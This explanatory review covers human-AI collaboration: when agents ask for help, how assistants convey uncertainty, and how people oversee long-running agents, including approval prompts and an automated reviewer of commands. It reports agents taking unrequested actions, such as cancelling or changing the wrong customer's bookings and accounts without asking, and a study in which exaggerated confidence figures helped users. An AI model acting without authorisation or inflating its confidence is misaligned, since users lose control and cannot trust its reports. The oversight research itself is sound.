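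Nalisnick and colleagues consider combination more natural in such situations because it lets the person's private knowledge influence the decision. In this example, though, her answer alone would not be enough to change the result. If she is equally accurate on both kinds of mole, and the model classifies a mole as harmless, her answer of "biopsy" lowers the probability that it is harmless from 0.80 to about 0.54. The combined answer would still be "harmless", even if she has known the patient for years. To change it, she would also have to indicate that she knows the patient, or be able to claim the case. Letting people take cases back seems a sensible addition to any automatic handover, although they can claim only the cases they see.

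### How much agents gain from help

Like the doctor, users of language-model agents know much of what the agent needs, but the agent can at least ask them for it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft research prototype on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. The agent could agree on a plan with a user simulated by a language model, and ask that user for help when it got stuck.

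| Who helped the agent | Tasks solved | Tasks in which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | None |
| A simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| A simulated user with notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback can greatly improve results. With the informed simulated user, the agent solved about 35 more tasks than it did alone but asked for help in only about 16, so requests for help can explain only part of the gain. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agent had none. Its notes included a human-written solution, which few real users could offer. The experiment does show that an agent can benefit from a knowledgeable partner without interrupting often.

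In a separate study, 12 people tried the prototype themselves. Six thought the agent could add an item to a shopping basket without asking, but participants wanted to approve payments. This roughly fits the threshold, since a wrong item in a basket does almost no harm. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when their request was vague. The developers had told it to try everything else before asking. They had no data on the right time to interrupt, so they settled on this instruction through informal trials.

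### Whether agents notice that they need to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied that timing more directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or made vague 1,131 pieces of information in 300 programming and database tasks, choosing information that an agent could not guess. In one task, the agent had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without a definition of "quick". The agent could get each missing piece only by asking a simulated colleague a specific question about it.

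With all the information supplied, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The agents were better at asking than these figures suggest, because overlooking one gap was enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its misses were independent, it would find all four gaps in a typical task about 14% of the time.

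The models also failed differently. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked about the database tasks and found only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but about two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude the task description without access to the database, it found only 11% of the gaps, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know. (The choir's agent may discover only at the booking page that the hotel has no lift.)

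Training can improve how well models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, and both its questions and its success rate improved, including on a type of task it had not trained on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask for information that affects the task and that users can provide. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

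*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When the agent stopped, the most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data cannot show how often it should have asked but didn't.

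The threshold rule also requires more caution when more is at stake, and here the evidence is less encouraging. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one version the agent should act, and in the other a small change means it should refuse or ask, so an agent that always acts, or never does, scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a mistake would have had consequences. On average, they held back correctly in 58.5% of cases where acting would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of cases that only called for a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

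In the tasks where the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned that reason. A better lookup would not have prevented those failures, but it can prevent others.

### What the agent's tools reveal

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied what a search tool returned while keeping the request the same. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match. When the tool listed both, 36 earlier agents cancelled one without asking in 20% of runs. When it showed only one but reported a total of two, they did so in 54%. Telling the agents to do only what the user's words authorised cut this to 9%, but it also made them hold back more often when only one reservation existed.

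Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the study, never acted in either situation. But when the tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Better judgment could not have helped, because the agent received the same kind of result whether one reservation existed or two. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent is allowed to look up differs between two situations, it will act without asking equally often in both, and any extra instruction to be careful will change its behaviour equally in both.

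They then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop, whose tool returned only the first match. When this was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account or used their payment details in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Few tools outside benchmarks seem to return only one match, so these rates don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice.

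Asking helped only when the answer could resolve the doubt. The two newest models made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these followed an answer that could not have identified the right customer, such as a repeated name and postcode, and none followed an answer that did. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the questions in those ten cases had no value. The best remedy was to make the tool ask for the street and release an account only if the street matched. When customers knew their street and gave it truthfully, the agents never touched the wrong account and completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when no second customer existed.

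This leads Zhao and colleagues to a stricter rule than the threshold. Before acting, an agent must confirm each assumption behind the action or have the user settle it, or else it must tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The rule applies regardless of how likely the assumption is to be false. It will produce some unnecessary questions, and it is hardly justified for low-stakes actions such as drafting a letter.

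It is probably the better rule for irreversible actions, because the threshold requires more precision than anyone is likely to have. To be reasonably confident that the choir's agent gets at least 99.5% of non-refundable bookings right, somebody would have to check about 600 of them without finding a mistake. The agent needs only a few seconds to look up whether a second hotel in Ghent has the same name.

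## Telling people how sure the system is and why

When an agent can't resolve a doubt by looking something up, it has to tell the user, who must then decide sensibly what to do. Suppose a man on blood-pressure tablets asks an assistant whether he can add a painkiller, and will probably act on the answer within the hour. The assistant may be able to make a usable estimate of its own reliability, for example by repeated sampling, but the estimate helps him only if it makes him more careful when the answer is wrong without putting him off when it is right.

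### What people infer from the answer alone

When an assistant gives no confidence figure, users have to judge by the prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the model's default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, their estimates were mostly too high. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating the right answer higher in only about 60% of right-wrong pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, so the models had useful information that was missing from their explanations.

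A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the length of the responses and how they expressed certainty ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). The shortest responses gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words, while the longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. People scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be chance.

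People gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when the model's wording was less confident. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more sharply. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

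Better information about the model's confidence could improve participants' decisions only if they had another way to find the right answer. Someone who learns that answer C is probably wrong still has to choose among A, B and D, and the questions were hard and most participants had no expertise in them. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time.

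### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedging, in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, exactly half of which were right. In one of these three groups, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The table gives the estimated share of questions that people answered correctly.

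| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges clearly helped people resist the AI's wrong answers, but people who saw these hedges still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI at all. The improvement from impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant.

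Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, since they couldn't have helped people pick out the wrong answers. With first-person hedges, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When a wrong answer had no hedge, these people were still correct about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges did as badly on unhedged wrong answers as those who saw no hedges.

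General wariness has drawbacks. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 without hedges. One complained that it was "very non-committal". Hedges also improve people's accuracy less as the assistant gets better. If the assistant were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get about 83% right without hedges and 86% with them. Having no AI would then be the worst option, at 77%. If a current assistant hedged half its answers, most of the hedged answers would be correct.

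*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a less encouraging study, in which hedging lowered both confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. The experiments are also getting old. Kim and colleagues collected their AI answers in July 2023, when chatbots were new to many people, and even the closest follow-up from 2026, described below, used the small model GPT-4o-mini. People may still react to hedges in much the same way, but the mistakes they have to catch have probably changed.

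### Numbers or words

The wording a system uses to express confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of readers relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about confidence, also scored 68%. Small differences between phrases are less reliable. "I'm pretty sure" scored 52%, but every figure is a multiple of four, which is consistent with 25 readers per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four readers, which may be chance. The effect of a hedge also depends on the setting. Kim's participants still agreed with 73% of the answers that carried a first-person hedge, although agreement is a looser measure than reliance because people may reach the same answer independently.

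Percentages look exact, and people can use them for simple comparisons. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people correctly placed more trust in the more reliable of two models after seeing percentages for each. It is less clear how people interpret a percentage attached to a single answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

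Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure medicine. Apart from a control group, each person saw one kind of indicator, such as a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or icons for sources. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The confidence display therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer detectably affected their trust.

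That last result is unsurprising, since a forecast is of little use once the outcome is known. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated an answer and had no decision to make. Still, the size of the first effect is a reason to doubt that a small grey label would stop someone from taking the wrong dose.

A third format replaces the percentage with a count, such as "of ten cases like this one, the system gets about nine right". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, found that this helped people adjust their reliance on an AI system that screened photographs for skin cancer. The format also makes clear what the number refers to, which would remove at least some of the confusion in Warren's interviews. It seems the best default for expressing confidence as a number, provided that someone has counted how often the system is right in similar cases.

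### The whole answer or each claim

An answer about two medicines may contain five claims, only one of which is doubtful. Marking the doubtful claim should direct the reader's attention better than giving a single score for the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this idea on 192 people with eight medical questions like those Kim and colleagues had used. Again, half of the AI's answers were right. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw darker shading on individual words the model was less certain about.

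None of the displays made people more accurate, and all four groups got between 62% and 66% right. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67% in the group with no display), with no significant evidence that the increase was limited to right answers. People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough that people felt they could judge the answer without leaving the page.

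The experiment doesn't show whether detail itself is a bad idea, because the displays also computed uncertainty differently. The shading showed token probabilities, which depend on wording as well as meaning, while the other two displays showed the model's own statements about its uncertainty, which are often overconfident. A display that marked doubtful claims accurately might do better. For now, a designer who adds detail should measure whether people still open the sources.

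### Why better calibrated scores may not help

The natural response is to improve the scores. Two experiments suggest that this may not be enough.

Cao and colleagues had people judge 15 photographs of moles, three of them cancerous, before seeing the prediction of a model that was right on 12. Some saw the model's raw probability and others a recalibrated one. Calibration made no significant difference to how well people relied on the model, unless the display also showed the result as a count. But the comparison was weak, because recalibration cut the average error on the 50 test images only from 11 percentage points to 6, and few people would notice that over 15 moles.

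*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports a more troubling experiment. Participants did four tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. They marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, standing in for an AI, and it was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated. People adjusted their mark only about half the time. The advice raised their accuracy on the paintings from 64% to 76%, but on every task they finished below the 80% they would have reached by copying it.

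Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a model of how people responded to advice and used it to search for a way to alter the advice's stated confidence that would improve people's final answers. The resulting change exaggerated the confidence. A formula of the type they used can turn a stated confidence of 60% into 80% without changing the recommendation. In new trials on all four tasks, people did better when the confidence was exaggerated than when it was reported unaltered.

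The researchers say this can mislead users and don't propose it for real products. It also works only where people rely on the system too little. Kim's participants agreed with 81% of the unhedged answers from a system that was right half the time, and exaggeration would have made their overreliance worse. Users might also learn to discount the figures, and the designer would then have to exaggerate further.

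The result mentioned earlier from *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) explains how a calibrated score can still mislead someone who has information of their own. In an invented example, an archivist sorts 200 photographs into "before 1940" and "after 1940". The model sees only a scan, but the archivist can also feel the paper. The table shows how many of the photographs really are from before 1940.

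| Model's confidence in "before 1940" | She agrees | She has doubts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 |
| 60% | 34 of 50 (68%) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 60 of 100 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and if she always follows it, she sorts 140 photographs correctly. She does best, with 144 correct, if she overrules it only when it is 80% confident and she has doubts. Overruling it only when it is 60% confident and she has doubts may look more sensible, but it gets 138 right. When the model is at 80%, the picture itself looks old, so her doubts must come from the paper, which isn't part of the model's input. When it is at 60%, her doubts probably come from the same blurry picture, and the 60% already reflects the blur.

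People would not guess this policy from the scores alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that calibrating the scores within each level of the person's own confidence is enough to let that person decide both rationally and optimally. In the example, the system would show 40% instead of 80% for the photographs that the model rates as old but that feel wrong to her. In data from four real tasks, people made better decisions on the tasks where the scores lined up better with their confidence. This supports the theory only modestly, because the tasks could differ in many other ways.

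The system also faces a practical obstacle, because it needs to measure how sure the archivist is before it can show her the right number.

### Asking the user to answer first

One way to find out is to have her record a judgment, and how sure she is of it, before she sees the system's. Human-computer interaction researchers have also studied this approach as a way to make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs with this aim, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", including asking people for their own decision first and delaying the suggestion. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, such designs reduced overreliance by prompting people to evaluate the advice critically. They also took more effort to use, and people liked the more demanding designs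 less. A product team that judges designs by user ratings would therefore tend to remove the ones that reduce overreliance.

People who answer before seeing the system's advice may also cling to their first answer. Cao's participants, who always answered first, showed this confirmation bias, and the count format helped reduce it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have accepted. For them, answering first might replace overreliance with underreliance.

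So the design suits people who already know something about the question, such as a radiologist or the archivist, when the decision is important enough to justify the effort. It makes less sense for the man with the blood-pressure tablets. He has no view on whether the two medicines interact, so forcing him to guess would give the assistant no useful information. He does know his medical history, and the assistant could ask about that before it answers.

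### When reasons help

Telling people *why* the system gave an answer ought to help them judge it. In experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that displaying a system's confidence improved people's performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, according to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, but added no improvement beyond that from confidence alone. If people accept more recommendations of every kind, they also accept more wrong ones. The longer explanations in the Steyvers experiment worked in much the same way. (On questions that have no right answer, the same effect is simply influence.)

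Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, summarises the finding as the value of explanations depending on effort. For example, if an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste 100 minutes, a check that catches every mistake saves five minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing if it takes ten. But if the explanation points to the exact sentence that settles the matter, the check takes one minute and is worth doing.

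By this standard, most explanations that assistants write are of little use. A paragraph on how a medicine works takes time to read and doesn't help the reader judge whether it is true. *AI, Take the Wheel* adds some evidence that the quality of an explanation matters. The system's confidence only weakly predicted whether participants switched answers, but the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* notes that an explanation can also help by showing where the model's reasoning differs from the user's. The user then has one disagreement to resolve instead of a whole argument to assess.

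The right amount of detail may also change from moment to moment. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose that a system for emergency crews should shorten its explanations when sensors detect stress or overload. They have not tested this, and a shortened explanation could leave out a warning that a tired person especially needs.

Links to sources can make an AI's answers easier to check, but only for people who open them. The thousand US chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed reported reviewing sources far more readily than asking the assistant how confident it was. In Kim's experiment, people opened at least one link for roughly a third of the AI answers, yet claimed about twice as often to have based their answer on reading the sources. One participant explained that they took the AI's answer to be right if the title of a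 link matched it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust when the source gives the claim little support. Warren's interviewees preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim, which shows them what the claim rests on without a click.

### One answer written three ways

The man's question can now have three answers. In the table, Pelovar is his blood-pressure tablet and Dolumin is the painkiller. Both drugs and the leaflet are invented.

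| What the assistant writes | What he can check |
|---|---|
| "Yes, you can take Dolumin with Pelovar. Pelovar relaxes the blood vessels, while Dolumin reduces inflammation, so they work in different ways and won't affect each other." | Nothing, unless he researches the whole question himself |
| "I'm not sure, but I think you can take Dolumin with Pelovar. I'm about 70% confident. Please check with a pharmacist." | The whole answer, if he can reach a pharmacist, but he doesn't know which part is doubtful |
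| "The Pelovar leaflet, under 'Other medicines', allows Dolumin 'for up to three days, unless you have kidney disease'. I don't know whether you have kidney disease. I found nothing about longer use, so ask a pharmacist if either applies to you." | The quotation, against the leaflet in the box; his own kidneys; and how long he means to take it |

The first version is the most pleasant to read and the most dangerous. Its explanation sounds medical but doesn't support the conclusion, because two medicines can work in different ways and still interact. The second version gives him a reason to be careful, and Kim's results suggest that "I'm not sure" will make him somewhat more likely to look elsewhere. But at eleven at night, with his back hurting and the pharmacy shut, he may decide that 70% is good enough. He may also think the figure means that the assistant has checked most of the facts.

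The third version has no percentage. It separates what the assistant found, what it couldn't find, and what only he knows, so he can see what to do about each doubt. Like the archivist's paper, the state of his kidneys can't be reflected in a score computed without it. Asking about his kidneys before mentioning the three days would be safer still, since he might stop reading at the word "allows".

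No experiment described here compared these three versions, and the third can fail too. He may find the quotation so reassuring that he never opens the box. If he does, he can spot an invented sentence in under a minute, but if the assistant left out a warning on another page of the leaflet, he will only find it by reading that page too.

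## Placing human checks in long-running work

The man with the blood-pressure tablets had one answer to check, but the user of an agent that works for hours has to decide which of its hundreds of steps to look at. Suppose a county's systems librarian asks an agent to move 80,000 catalogue records into new software overnight. The agent will rewrite the records, merge duplicates, delete the old database and email borrowers their new logins. She could watch it all night, approve every step, or inspect the result in the morning.

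### Why watching fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operators the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which people do badly after long periods of inactivity.

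Bainbridge cites laboratory studies which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but this didn't solve the problem because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

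Even an alert operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only ask whether the results look acceptable. The librarian is in the same position when her agent compares thousands of records for duplicates.

Taking over from an automatic system is hard because skills fade without practice and because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this, and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period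 in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. The most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Some skills fade more than others. Inside Science describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner's team had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator while testers switched off parts of the automation and introduced failures. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out the next step. This is a concern for people who supervise agents, because almost all of their work is this kind of thinking.

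Automated aids can also make people miss problems they would otherwise have noticed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Those with only the instruments did better than those who had the aid.

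A related study, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared the same events with and without an aid. It found that people missed events because they had the aid, not because they generally tend to become complacent. But the aid modestly improved their performance on the events where it made no error. So an aid can be worth having even if it makes people worse at catching its failures. If it fails on 2% of events and lowers people's accuracy on those by 40 percentage points, a one-point gain on the other 98% outweighs the loss, as long as all events matter equally. In aviation, though, a single missed engine failure can matter more than a hundred routine successes.

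### A fatal test drive

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept changing its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian, and did not correctly predict her path. The operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car sounded an alert only in the last fifth of a second.

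The board named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

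The operator had a clear duty to watch the road and failed to do so. But Uber had removed or disabled most of the safeguards that could have made up for her lapse. A company that puts many operators in cars night after night on roads where almost nothing happens should expect some of them to stop watching.

### What approval prompts catch

An approval prompt seems to avoid the vigilance problem because the agent stops and waits for an answer. The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of prompts asking permission for an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

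These figures suggest that people take plans more seriously, but neither measures the share of harmful actions they catch. If 98% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. Users may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way. Measuring how often people catch harmful actions requires showing them actions known to be harmful.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic used a research vendor that hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it, while an automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

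By Anthropic's figures, the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. They stopped only six commands that it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that an automated reviewer had allowed, but the study didn't test this.

Several features of the study could have lowered the human catch rate. The testers worked in an artificial environment on projects that weren't their own, so they had nothing to lose if the agent deleted something. They were also paid, and may have wanted to finish. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the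 fastest clickers.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the results to justify making the automated reviewer the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people become careless when they are constantly asked to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Automated reviewers miss harmful actions too, including 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

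Weaker evidence from real use also favors the automated reviewer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

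The rule for imperfect reviewers, which the choir secretary's bookings illustrated, shows how a low catch rate reduces the value of a prompt. Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are wrong, each wrong command causes damage and lost benefit equivalent to 200 minutes, and each prompt takes the user one minute.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Minutes saved per prompt | Minutes spent per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
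| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 4.00 | 1 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.68 | 1 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.54 | 1 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.20 | 1 |

With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch at least a quarter of the wrong commands to justify the prompt. The average tester would provide about half the benefit needed. Even testers early in a session catch less than a quarter, so showing people fewer prompts of the same kind might not be enough.

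The result depends heavily on the stakes and the burden of checking. If a wrong command wasted 2,000 minutes, the average tester's check would save 5.4 minutes and be well worth having. A reflexive click takes only a few seconds, but the agent may have sat idle for an hour before the user noticed it was waiting.

When an agent asks for permission at every step, many users turn off some or all of the prompts instead of reviewing each step carefully. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

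### How experienced users supervise

Experienced users seem to replace approval with a different kind of supervision. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its next stop.)

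Anthropic thinks users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that regulators should therefore focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action.

The argument against mandatory prompts is reasonable, but interruptions are weak evidence of good monitoring. Users most often interrupted, in 32% of cases, to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading any of its work. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Its data can't show how many mistakes these users missed.

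Interviews suggest that developers rarely monitor coding agents closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 frequent users of these agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked, relying instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Some who spotted a mistake partway through found that redirecting the agent didn't work and had to start again with a better prompt.

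These developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files that the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later. Small pieces also reduced the need for live monitoring, since the agent finished each one quickly.

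Most Claude Code turns are also short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest are getting longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is well past the half-hour limit in the vigilance studies, although those studies used displays where little happened, and someone reading an agent's log is more likely to be overwhelmed than bored.

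### Do reviewers become less careful?

Developers can also review an agent's code after it has finished. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of review changes with experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of the program.

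Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same. Approval of human programmers' changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

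Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good. They may have been overloaded, which would fit the increase in the typical wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have started approving by habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that someone who had rationally come to trust an agent would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely.

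The study by Yu and colleagues shows that experienced reviewers approve more and comment less, but it can't show that they miss more mistakes. A reviewer who has good reason to expect fewer mistakes also has good reason to spend less time looking for them. And if the code improved, reviewers would find less to comment on however carefully they read it. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

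### Does oversight wear people out?

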